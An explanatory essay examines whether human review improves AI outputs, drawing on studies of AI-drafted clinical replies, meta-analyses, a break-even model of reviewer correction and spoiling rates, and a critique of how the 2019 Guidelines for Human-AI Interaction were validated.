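# Does human review improve AI outputs? The evidence, and what the human-AI interaction guidelines claim

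## What does it mean for human review to improve an AI output?

In human review, a person inspects an AI system's output before anyone uses it, and accepts, edits or rejects it. Doctors review drafted letters this way, translators review machine translations, programmers review generated code, and officials review automated decisions about welfare benefits. Organisations have several reasons for human review, including legal responsibility, but the usual justification is that the reviewer will catch mistakes, making the output more accurate and more trustworthy.

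Human review does not necessarily improve AI outputs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that people and machines work better in combination as a misleading assumption in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS argues that people may struggle to interpret what a system produces, and then either rely on it too heavily or hesitate to overrule it when it is wrong. A test of the assumption has to specify what the combination should be better than, because the same experiment can count as a success or a failure depending on the comparison.

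### A doctor and a drafted reply

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. When a patient sent a message, the language model GPT-4 drafted a reply using the message and selected parts of the patient's record. The clinician saw the message and the draft side by side and chose whether to start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let anyone send a draft straight to the patient.

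One patient, who had just had norovirus, was due to send in a stool sample. The AI draft confirmed that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and suggested sending the sample after that. The doctor's reply opened with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, and explained what would happen if the test value came back high. The doctor's reply is warmer and more complete, but calling it more accurate would require someone to judge both texts against a standard. The study instead measured how often doctors started from the draft (58% of 919 replies), how many of its words they kept, and how long the reply took.

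Even the 58% needs careful interpretation, because in 302 of the 529 replies that began as drafts, less than a tenth of the wording matched in the end. Doctors who kept more than that took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for a blank reply, so there was no detectable time saving. The adoption rate also seems to be weak evidence of safe use, which Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take it to imply, because the amount of wording kept doesn't show whether doctors kept wrong sentences or deleted right ones. This problem is common in similar studies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, with message length and the amount of editing as common measures. It reports that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Such heavy editing shows that doctors wanted something different,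 but not how many errors they removed.

The Dutch doctors were editing AI outputs. Other reviewers only approve or reject a finished output, and somebody has to replace the ones they reject. In other cases, the AI output is advice and a person makes the decision, as when a radiologist sees a computer's reading of a scan before writing their own. Most of the experimental evidence concerns advice. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a person made the final decision after input from the AI.

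Timing matters too. Some experimenters show the advice from the start, while others ask people to answer first, then show the advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people judge when to follow AI advice, and 20 of them used the answer-first procedure. That is convenient for researchers, because it reveals what the advice changed. But the doctor with a draft on the screen has not written an answer first, so results from answer-first experiments may carry over imperfectly to ordinary review. (In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were also lay people or crowd workers, who are not the people most likely to review AI output for a living.)

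### Better than what?

The performance of people working with an AI can be compared with that of people alone, the AI alone, or whichever of those two does better. Vaccaro and colleagues use the term *human augmentation* for a combination that beats people alone, and *human-AI synergy* for one that beats both people alone and the AI alone. The comparison with the AI alone bears most directly on review. In that comparison, the *review gain* is the quality of the reviewed output minus the quality of the same output without review.

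An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows how far the baselines can come apart. The experimenters used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks. Two of them came out like this:

| | Fake hotel reviews | Bird images |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Difference from people alone | +14 points | +9 points |
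| Difference from AI alone | −4 points | +17 points |
| Difference from the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

In the hotel review task, people were 14 points more accurate with the AI than without it, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In the bird task, people with the AI were more accurate than either people alone or the AI alone. Had they scored 78%, human review would still have improved on the AI's output by 5 points, but the result would have been less accurate than people working without the AI.

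Which baseline to use depends on the alternative. If the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, using the AI alone isn't an option, and augmentation is the relevant test. If the output would otherwise go out unchecked, the relevant test is the review gain. An organisation free to choose any arrangement should care about synergy, because without it the organisation could use whichever is better alone, the person or the AI. Many studies report only augmentation, which is also the easiest test to pass when the AI is good. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes work that measures only whether the joint result beats the person alone, and not whether people followed the AI when they should have.

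To pool experiments that score performance in different units, researchers convert each difference to a common scale. *Hedges' g* is the difference between two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If one group averages 69% and another 64%, and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the uncorrected value is 0.5. The correction multiplies this by roughly 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of participants, which lowers it by about 4% with 20 people and about 0.4% with 200. A positive *g* means the human-AI combination did better than the baseline, and a negative *g* means it did worse. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, *g* is 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against the better of people alone and AI alone, so the choice of baseline changes the sign. Because *g* measures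 a difference relative to spread, the same 5-point difference would give a *g* of about 1 if the standard deviation were 5, though the number of extra errors would be the same.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose each output is either right or wrong, and a person reviews all of them. Three numbers then settle the result:

- *a*, the AI's accuracy, is the share of its outputs that are right.
- *c*, the correction rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer turns into right ones.
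- *s*, the spoiling rate, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones.

After review, the right outputs are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

reviewed accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtract *a* to get the review gain, (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*. This is positive exactly when

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

For review to improve accuracy, the rate at which the reviewer corrects wrong outputs, divided by the rate at which they spoil right ones, has to exceed the AI's ratio of right to wrong outputs. That ratio rises quickly with the AI's accuracy, from 4 at 80% to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

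A reviewer who fixes 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right outputs (*c* = 0.40, *s* = 0.05, a ratio of 8) raises the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time. In 100 outputs, the first AI makes 20 errors. The reviewer fixes 8 of them and spoils 4 of the 80 right outputs, so accuracy rises to 84%. The second AI makes only 5 errors. The reviewer fixes 2 of them but spoils 4.75 of the 95 right outputs on average, so accuracy falls to 92.25%. Review raises accuracy only if the AI's own accuracy, *a*, is below the break-even point of *c*/(*c* + *s*), which is about 89% for this reviewer.

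The reviewer is the same in both cases, but the better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. Even a reviewer who is good at catching errors can still make outputs worse overall. If the AI is 95% accurate and the reviewer spoils 5% of its correct outputs, the reviewer must fix 95% of the wrong ones to break even.

Real reviewers can be much worse than the invented one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI designed to be right on 75% of the listings. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They therefore overrode about 28% of the right advice (*s* ≈ 0.28) and 39% of the wrong advice (*c* ≈ 0.39). The ratio of *c* to *s* was about 1.4, and they needed 3 to match the AI's accuracy.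 Their final accuracy was about 64%, 11 points lower than if they had accepted all the advice. At these rates, review would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but the experimenters excluded professional dealers, who might well have done better. Every participant had AI advice, so the experiment has no figure for people working alone and cannot show whether the advice helped. It does show that a large negative review gain can occur with real people.

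### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error as equally bad, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. A reviewer who corrects a wrong drug dose but garbles a harmless sentence elsewhere leaves accuracy unchanged and makes the output much safer for the patient. In the 95% example, the reviewer fixes 2 errors per 100 outputs and introduces 4.75. Review would still be worth having if the errors it removes are more than about 2.4 times as harmful as those it adds. So a fall in accuracy does not by itself prove that review was a mistake, though anyone who defends review on these grounds needs evidence that the errors it removes are the more serious ones.

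Reviewer time is missing as well. A small gain in accuracy may cost more than it is worth, and a reviewer who adds nothing still has to be paid. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a framework for deciding when an organisation can deploy an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out multi-step work by itself. They add the cost of human review to the cost of running the agent, and they allow a separate limit on severe failures. They also reverse the break-even question by asking how effective reviewers must be for the whole system to meet a reliability target with a given agent. This is useful because people who deploy such systems often assume a level of reviewer effectiveness without measuring it.

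The values of *c* and *s* may also change as the AI improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a checker should look for a single defect in a draft, weighing the minutes spent looking against the minutes lost if the defect escapes. If the defect is there, the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find a defect. The rarer defects are, the sooner the checker should stop. In one of Lijo's examples, a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. When one draft in five is defective, the best checker spends about 16 minutes on a draft and catches 96% of defects. At one in twenty, this falls to 9 minutes and 83%, and at one in a hundred, to less than a minute and 15%.

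So the correction rate can collapse without anyone being lazy. This is a model, not a measurement, and it assumes the checker never spoils a sound draft, so it covers only the correction half of the formula. But there are other reasons to expect *c* to fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how much AI output people can realistically review, cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. The effect on *s* is less clear, though a reviewer who looks less probably also spoils fewer sound drafts. The break-even point depends only on the ratio *c*/*s*, so it would not move if both rates fell in proportion, and it seems hard to say in advance which falls faster.

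Correction also involves at least two steps, which the formula combines into one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which includes noticing that something is wrong, from intervention, which means stopping, overriding or changing it. Intervention was trivial in the used-car task because there were only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one left the right one. A doctor who notices that a draft is wrong still has to know the right answer, and may replace one mistake with another. That replacement counts towards neither *c* nor *s* and leaves accuracy unchanged.

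### Unfamiliar cases

Accuracy always refers to some set of cases. *Robustness* is how well a system's performance holds up on cases that differ from those its makers built and tested it on. A system can be very accurate but not very robust. The EDPS gives the example of a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, conditions that were scarce in its training data.

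This complicates the arithmetic, since a single value of *a* may hide two very different ones. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of familiar cases and 70% of unfamiliar ones, and that one case in ten is unfamiliar. The reviewer from the worked example lowers accuracy by 2.75 points on the familiar cases and raises it by 8.5 on the unfamiliar ones. Because familiar cases are so much more common, reviewing everything still loses about 1.6 points overall, even though review does real good exactly where the AI is weak. (This supposes that *c* and *s* are the same for both kinds of case. Unfamiliar cases may be hard for the reviewer too, and a person supervising a car may have no time to react.)

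### Reliance and trust

A reviewer can err by accepting AI output that is wrong (*overreliance*) or by rejecting or altering output that is right (*underreliance*). When only two answers are possible, the overreliance rate is 1 − *c* and the underreliance rate is *s*. With free text, the rates match these values less closely. For example, a doctor who rewrites a good draft into another good reply has underrelied on the draft and wasted a few minutes, but hasn't spoiled the reply.

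In the used-car experiment, underreliance did more harm than overreliance. Mishra and colleagues found that people rejected right advice in about 21% of trials and accepted wrong advice in about 15%. Public worry, however, tends to centre on overreliance and on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough regard for contrary evidence.

*Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both mistakes by telling right output from wrong and acting on the difference. Researchers disagree about how to count it. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the person sticks with it. The older convention counts this as overreliance. A newer one, which Raees and Papangelis found in about as many studies, excludes the case because the person never faced a disagreement and the AI may have changed nothing. Overreliance rates from different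 experiments are therefore not always comparable. The dispute doesn't affect the review gain, because the final answer is wrong under either convention.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that drew on research about autopilots, ship navigation and industrial control, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a system and lack the time to switch it on. The review gives examples of both too much reliance and too little. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, and it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so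 lost much of their benefit.

*Trustworthiness* is how far a system or its output deserves to be depended on. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. They also require *specificity*, which matters a lot for review. Trust should follow the capability of the particular function in use, including its changes from moment to moment, rather than the capability of the system as a whole.

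Calibration helps little without specificity. Suppose a reviewer correctly believes that an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and so follows it on a random 80% of them. The reviewer will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions, 12 points worse than if they had accepted every answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that we can't tell much about accuracy from how often people follow an AI unless we also know when they follow it. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3%, if they override only right answers, to 100%, if they override only wrong ones.

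Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They call automation *trustworthy* if it performs efficiently and reliably, and *trustable* if people can tell when to depend on it. These qualities can conflict, because the best-performing algorithms may be the hardest to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better when the outcome depends on a person's judgement about when to step in.

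## What do the 2019 Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction say about review and correction?

Fifteen years after Lee and See's review, AI had spread to everyday consumer software. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gave designers of that software 18 short rules, condensed from more than 20 years of advice from academic research and industry. Most of the authors worked at Microsoft. Researchers still use the guidelines. For example, *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026), a paper on correcting AI-generated records of what people eat, cites them on how to divide correction work between the user and the system.

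Several of the guidelines concern mistakes, but none requires a person to check an output before using it. Amershi and colleagues did not study accuracy, so they present no evidence that such checks make outputs more accurate.

### The guidelines that bear on review

Amershi and colleagues sort the guidelines by when they apply: initially (G1 and G2), during interaction (G3 to G6), when wrong (G7 to G11) and over time (G12 to G18). Nine of the 18 guidelines concern review or correction. The examples in the table come from design practitioners who tested the guidelines on popular products.

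| Guideline | What the designer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Let users know how often to expect mistakes | A music app introduces songs with "we think you'll like" |
| G7. Support efficient invocation | Let users call up the AI easily | A user highlights part of an image to search for that part |
| G8. Support efficient dismissal | Let users ignore it or send it away easily | A user says "nevermind" to a voice assistant |
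| G9. Support efficient correction | Let users fix or undo errors easily | A user drags a marker on the map when a navigation app has the wrong parking spot |
| G10. Scope services when in doubt | Ask, or do less, if the user's goal is unclear | A phone keyboard offers three or four words and leaves the choice to the user |
| G11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Give users access to an explanation | A shop puts a "Why recommended" link by a product |
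| G15. Encourage granular feedback | Let users express preferences as they go | A user marks an email as important after the filter missed it |
| G16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Show how an action will affect later behaviour | A pop-up after a "dislike" explains that fewer such songs will follow |
| G17. Provide global controls | Let users set what the AI monitors and how it behaves | A photo app lets users switch on location history, so that it can group pictures by place |

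G9 is the guideline closest to review. Its full description is "Make it easy to edit, refine, or recover when the AI system is wrong." It applies after the AI has made a mistake and the user, presumably, has noticed. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* describes an older distinction between the *gulf of execution*, the effort of turning an intention into the right actions in the software, and the *gulf of evaluation*, the effort of finding out whether those actions had the intended result. G9 mostly narrows the first gulf, whereas checking an AI output is closer to the second. If a doctor can edit a drafted reply as easily as any other text, the software meets G9, but the doctor may still overlook a wrong sentence in the draft.

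In the products that the practitioners tried, users could often notice errors easily, because people know where they parked, which reminder they wanted and whether an email matters to them. One practitioner praised a search engine that corrected the spelling of a query but kept the original one click away, and the person who typed a query is the best judge of which version they meant. With outputs like these, users should fix nearly every error they see and make almost no correct output worse, so they mostly need easy editing. The practitioners' complaints are consistent with this. One activity tracker let users delete a step count but not change it, and one shop kept recommending things that the user had just bought, with no way to deselect them.

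In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people judging used-car prices could easily override the AI's advice but couldn't reliably tell when it was wrong. Easy editing reduces the effort of making bad changes as well as good ones, so it may raise both the correction rate and the spoiling rate. The review gain depends on the balance between them.

Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019), who also co-wrote the paper, illustrate G9 in a short article with the same title, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*. Their example is Auto Alt Text, a Microsoft feature that writes descriptions of pictures, which screen readers can read aloud to blind people. Anyone preparing a document can change a description by clicking a button in the toolbar. They can see the picture, so they are well placed to judge the description if they look at it, but G9 doesn't affect whether they do.

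G2 and G11 have more to do with telling right outputs from wrong ones. The description of G2 refers to how often the system may make mistakes, a general error rate that helps with calibration but not specificity, in Lee and See's terms. An explanation under G11 is about a particular output, so it could in principle expose a bad reason for that output.

G15 to G17 are mainly about later outputs. An email user who marks a missed message as important has corrected one message and may also have improved the filter. In the arithmetic of review, this kind of feedback can raise *a*, the AI's accuracy on future cases, if the system learns from it, but it doesn't necessarily fix the current output. Vorvoreanu and colleagues describe an Excel feature that summarises a user's data and shows the question "Is this helpful?" next to each suggestion, but answering "no" doesn't fix the suggestion.

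*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a later, separate list, gives more detailed advice about correction. It advises designers to show corrected content immediately, let people correct their own corrections, and weigh a feature's benefit against the effort of fixing its mistakes, because people tend to drop a feature if doing the task themselves seems easier. The Dutch doctors, who saved no detectable time even when they kept part of a draft, were arguably near that point. The list also includes a warning that the 2019 guidelines lack: "Never rely on corrections to make up for low-quality results." It says this reliance may erode people's trust in the app and reduce the feature's value. This could happen even if users caught every error.

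### Why correction should be easy

The case for the 2019 guidelines starts from the premise that AI errors are common. AI features make inferences under uncertainty, so they produce false positives and false negatives. They may also respond differently to the same input after a model update or when it comes from a different user. This makes it hard to follow two older principles of interface design, consistency (software should look and behave predictably) and error prevention. Amershi and colleagues cite research suggesting that unpredictable behaviour confuses users, erodes their confidence and leads them to abandon the technology. Vorvoreanu and colleagues write that AI systems will inevitably be wrong or uncertain at times. If designers can't prevent every error, they can at least make each one easy for the user to deal with.

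This seems right. A wrong parking spot matters less if the user can move the marker in a second than if they have to hunt through the settings. But the argument applies only to errors that users notice. It would hold even if users noticed only a tenth of all errors, so it can't support the assumption that having a person review the output makes it accurate.

Amershi and colleagues mention verification by people in two places. First, they write that the difficulty of preventing errors has contributed to a large body of research on explanations, which aims to help people verify proposed actions and so make unwarranted or dangerous ones less likely. They don't report whether verification works. Second, they credit Donald Norman and Kristina Höök with earlier recommendations for safeguards against unwanted actions by intelligent systems, such as verification steps or control over a system's level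 of autonomy.

### Permission and undo

In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1994), Norman, a cognitive scientist known for his work on design, discussed software "agents" that would schedule meetings, answer mail and book hotels for their users. He wrote that users need to feel comfortable that the software will take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission, and that they can always trace what it did and undo whatever they consider unwarranted. This is the closest the essay comes to describing a "verification step", a phrase it does not use.

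Norman is mainly concerned that people feel in control. They must be comfortable with what software does for them, partly through understanding it and partly through having confidence in it. Norman thinks the public's lack of confidence in automation is justified, given the poor safety record of large, complex systems, and wants users to have a technical guarantee that everything is under control as well as reassurance. But asking users for permission mainly protects them against actions they don't want. A user can approve a hotel booking they want without noticing that it has the wrong date.

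Norman also predicted that people may at first want to know every action the software takes for them, but will find complete reports annoying once they trust it. They will still want the option of seeing those reports, just as many people like being able to review their bank records each month although they seldom find an error. If he is right, inspection declines as reliability rises, as it does in Lijo's model.

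Höök's *Steps to take before intelligent user interfaces become real* (2000) is the other source that Amershi and colleagues cite for verification steps. Jameson (2009), in *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing*, names both essays among the inspirations for an analysis that compares the usability problems of AI to the side effects of a medicine. One side effect relevant to review is that people who delegate a task become less skilled at it, and the loss tends to grow over time. Jameson notes that this is often fine, because people may prefer to learn about other things. It is more of a problem for someone whose job is to judge whether the AI did the task properly. Jameson suggests letting users make some of the decisions themselves, or giving them reports afterwards on how the system did the work.

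### When to act, ask or wait

The most important source for the guidelines is probably Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a *mixed-initiative* interface, the user and an automated service can each take the lead as they work towards the user's goal. Horvitz, who later co-wrote the 2019 paper, set out 12 principles for such interfaces, and Amershi and colleagues count 8 of their 18 guidelines as matching principles in that work. Some matches are obvious. Horvitz wanted people to be able to start and stop automated services efficiently (compare G7 and G8) and to refine their results (G9). Horvitz also preferred a system to do less, but do it correctly, when it was uncertain (G10).

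The paper's example is LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using a text classifier that Horvitz's team had initially trained on about 1,000 messages. If the probability was high enough, LookOut looked for a date and time in the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could review and edit before saving. If it couldn't find a specific time, it displayed the most relevant day, week or month instead. Horvitz gives data on how long users looked at a message before they wanted help, but none on how many wrong appointments users caught.

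LookOut had three options: to act, to ask the user, or to wait. To choose between acting and waiting, Horvitz assigns a utility, meaning a number for how good the result is for the user, to each of four outcomes. The system either acts or waits, and the user either wants the service or doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants it. The expected utilities are:

acting: *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

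waiting: *p* × *u*(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(wait, unwanted)

Write *B* for the benefit of acting when the user wants the service, which is *u*(act, wanted) − *u*(wait, wanted). Write *L* for the loss from acting when they don't, which is *u*(wait, unwanted) − *u*(act, unwanted). Setting the two expected utilities equal gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *L*/(*B* + *L*)

The system should act when *p* is above *p*\* and otherwise wait. If the loss from a wrong action, *L*, is four times the gain from a right one, *B*, then *p*\* is 4/5, so the system should act only when it is more than 80% confident. Suppose each right action gains 1 unit. Acting on ten emails at 90% confidence gains 9 units and loses 4, whereas acting on ten at 70% gains 7 and loses 12.

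The threshold depends on the circumstances. An unwanted pop-up does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, which raises *L* and therefore *p*\*. Someone in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which raises *B* and lowers *p*\*. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly.

Asking has its own utilities. A question is a small nuisance, but much less of one than an unwanted action. Suppose it always costs 0.2 units, so that the outcomes, measured against doing nothing, look like this:

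| | User wants the service | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +1 | −4 |
| Ask | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than waiting when 0.8*p* exceeds 0.2(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above 20%. Acting is better than asking only when 0.2*p* exceeds 3.8(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above 95%. So the system should wait below 20%, ask between 20% and 95%, and act above 95%. Being able to ask raises the confidence needed to act from 80% to 95%.

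Much of the same reasoning applies to asking a human reviewer, but in Horvitz's framework the case for asking depends on how accurate the answers are. LookOut asked about the user's own wishes, which the user can be expected to know, whereas a reviewer may not know whether an output is right. Suppose that the AI's proposed action is either right or wrong, with the same payoffs as before, and that the reviewer gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time in either case. Asking is then worth 0.6 when the action is right and −1 when it is wrong, and the range of confidence in which asking is the best option shrinks from 20–95% to about 63–88%. If the reviewer made errors at the same rates as the used-car participants, who rejected 28% of right advice and accepted 61% of wrong advice, either acting or waiting would be better than asking at every level of confidence. The payoffs are invented, and the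 result would change if asking were less of a burden or mistakes did more harm.

### What the guidelines left out

Amershi and colleagues left Horvitz's fourth principle, inferring the ideal action in light of costs, benefits and uncertainties, out of the 2019 list because it requires decisions about how to build the AI model, and they wanted rules that someone could check by looking at an interface. They dropped the advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning" for similar reasons. They do say that designers and model developers should work together on such matters, for example by displaying several options until the model is good enough to act on the user's behalf.

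The exclusion makes sense for a checklist, but it removes the part of Horvitz's work that would be most useful for organising review. Under G10, a system should do less when in doubt. The acceptable level of doubt depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the guidelines contain no method for working that out.

An early version of the list also included "fallback to a human where appropriate" and "informing the user when to take control". The team found few applications of either in the products it examined, decided that both were instances of G10, and removed them as separate guidelines. But the final description of G10 covers uncertainty about the user's *goals*. A system can be quite sure what the user wants and unsure whether its output is correct, as when a doctor asks for a reading of an ambiguous scan. That is the situation in which handing over to a person would matter most,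 and the wording of G10 doesn't clearly include it. (At least one practitioner read G10 more broadly, complaining that an email filter never asked for help with a message it was unsure how to classify.)

The team dropped "Build trust" at the first stage because they considered it too vague to design for directly. Amershi and colleagues later explain that they preferred specific, observable guidelines that are "likely to contribute to building trust", but they did not test whether the guidelines do so. More trust is also not always the right aim, as Lee and See argued. An accurate statement of the error rate under G2 should lower the trust of users who started out with too much.

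### How Amershi and colleagues validated the guidelines

In the first of four phases, the team collected 168 potential guidelines from industry guidelines and product reviews, public articles about AI design, and scholarly papers. Three team members grouped these into 35 concepts. They then removed those that seemed too vague, too specific to one kind of AI ("establish that the bot is not human"), or not specific to AI at all ("display output effectively"). This left 20 guidelines.

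In the second phase, 11 members of the team each spent an hour looking for applications and violations of the 20 guidelines in AI products or features of their choice, 13 in total. The method was a variant of *heuristic evaluation*, in which evaluators inspect an interface for breaches of a list of usability rules, but here the main purpose was to test the list. The team then merged some guidelines, dropped others and split one, "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal", into what became G7, G8 and G9, which left 18 guidelines.

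In the third phase, a user study, the team recruited 49 practitioners through mailing lists at a large software company. All had at least a year's experience of working in or studying human-computer interaction, and eleven were university interns. Each checked one AI feature of a product they already knew, such as an email filter or a route planner, against the guidelines, one at a time. They first decided whether the guideline was relevant to the feature. If it was, they looked for examples and rated each on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied". The study covered 20 products, two from each of 10 categories.

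Before counting, the team cleaned up the answers. It removed 55 duplicates, for instance, and reclassified as violations 20 cases in which someone had chosen "does not apply" for a guideline that the product had in fact broken. That left 785 examples:

| Practitioners' judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 313 | 40% |
| Violation | 277 | 35% |
| Neutral | 89 | 11% |
| Does not apply | 106 | 14% |

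Amershi and colleagues treat both applications and violations of a guideline as evidence that it is relevant. That is reasonable for their purpose, since people can only spot a violation if the guideline makes sense for the product. But the combined count could have been the same whether following the guidelines made products better, worse or no different. If every product had violated G9, they would have recorded strong evidence that G9 is relevant.

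"Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction" reports that practitioners found at least one application or violation of every guideline in every product category. This doesn't quite fit with its finding that nobody reported an instance of G10 for the social networks or of G14 ("Update and adapt cautiously") for the activity trackers. Some practitioners found these two guidelines hard to judge in a single session. One pointed out that assessing G10 might require knowing what goes on behind the scenes. That is a difficulty for a guideline about doubt, because a user who sees a confident answer can't tell whether the system should have been in doubt.

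G2 and G11, the guidelines most useful for judging an output, were among those that products violated much more often than they followed. One navigation app described its suggestion as the "best route" without giving the criteria, and a practitioner complained that a travel-time estimate came with no indication of its accuracy. So around 2018, when the study took place, popular products often gave users little help in deciding when to rely on them.

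The practitioners also rated how clear each guideline was, and the team revised nine guidelines in response. In the fourth phase, the team asked 11 experienced designers and researchers from the same company to compare the old and new wordings. They preferred the new version of every guideline except G15. The team kept that revision anyway because it made G15 easier to tell apart from G17. Five of the 11 still found it somewhat hard to distinguish G1 from G2.

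The validation therefore tested the guidelines' relevance and clarity. It did not measure whether users of a product that followed G9 caught more errors, made fewer bad decisions, came to less harm or trusted the product more appropriately. Later researchers ran survey experiments on the guidelines' effects, but the 2019 paper does not compare products with and without them. Short citations can obscure this. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), for example, accurately calls the guidelines "evidence-based" and mentions the 49 professionals and 20 applications, but a reader could easily take this to mean that the guidelines had improved results for users.

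The choice of products also limits the findings. Online shopping, music, photo albums and step counts are mostly low-stakes, and Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that high-risk or highly regulated areas, such as semi-autonomous vehicles, robot-assisted surgery and financial systems, may need specialised guidelines. They cite earlier work by Bunt and colleagues suggesting that explanations may matter less for music recommendations than for medical or financial decisions, so the relative importance of the guidelines could change with the stakes. Amershi and colleagues also warn that a system may follow the guidelines on social norms and bias and still have serious effects on people's lives or livelihoods.

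## Has following such guidelines been shown to improve results?

People who read about a product generally expect to like it more when it follows the 2019 guidelines. *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) found this in 18 survey experiments, one for each guideline. The researchers were from Microsoft and Purdue University, and two of them, Vorvoreanu and Amershi, had helped write the guidelines. The study did not measure whether the guidelines make anyone's work more accurate, and the IBM researchers who later wrote principles for generative AI did not measure this for their principles either.

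### Kelso and Ione

Each experiment was a *factorial survey*, in which people read short descriptions of a situation while the researchers vary particular details. Li and colleagues recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and screened out those with little experience of the relevant kind of software. Each participant read about two fictional products with the same AI feature, one of which followed the guideline while the other broke it. The products had the names Kelso and Ione, assigned at random. (This was a wise precaution, because several participants turned out to like the name Kelso.)

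All the products were office software or search engines. The team wanted products with medium stakes because they thought people might not notice any effect in a low-stakes product such as a music recommender, and that experts should evaluate high-stakes products such as autonomous vehicles. Some participants read that both products sometimes made mistakes but worked well most of the time, while others read that both sometimes made mistakes and sometimes worked well. After each description, participants rated 13 aspects of the product on seven-point scales, including how much they would trust it and how in control they would feel. They then saw the two descriptions side by side, chose a product and explained their choice.

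The team collected 1,300 responses. Two experiments, on G2 and G16, failed the *manipulation check*, which tests whether participants perceived the intended difference. Dropping both experiments left 1,155 responses, and removing people who failed an attention check left 1,043, or 60 to 69 per experiment.

The experiment on G2, which asks designers to make clear how often the AI may be wrong, failed. One product introduced its slide designs with "Here are designs you might like" and the other with "Here are designs you will like". Of 60 attentive participants, 22 could not tell the products apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product might perform. This suggests that a hedging word is a poor way to convey an error rate, although practitioners in the 2019 study had accepted similar wording ("we think you'll like") as an application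 of G2. The experiment can't show whether stating an error rate helps people.

### Editable slides

The G9 experiment compared two presentation products that suggested slide layouts, only one of which let users change a layout after selecting it. Of the 60 participants, 56 (93%) chose the editable product, and it scored better on all 13 ratings. The effect sizes, in generalized eta squared, were 0.32 for feeling in control, 0.20 for trust, 0.19 for reliability and 0.18 for feeling productive.

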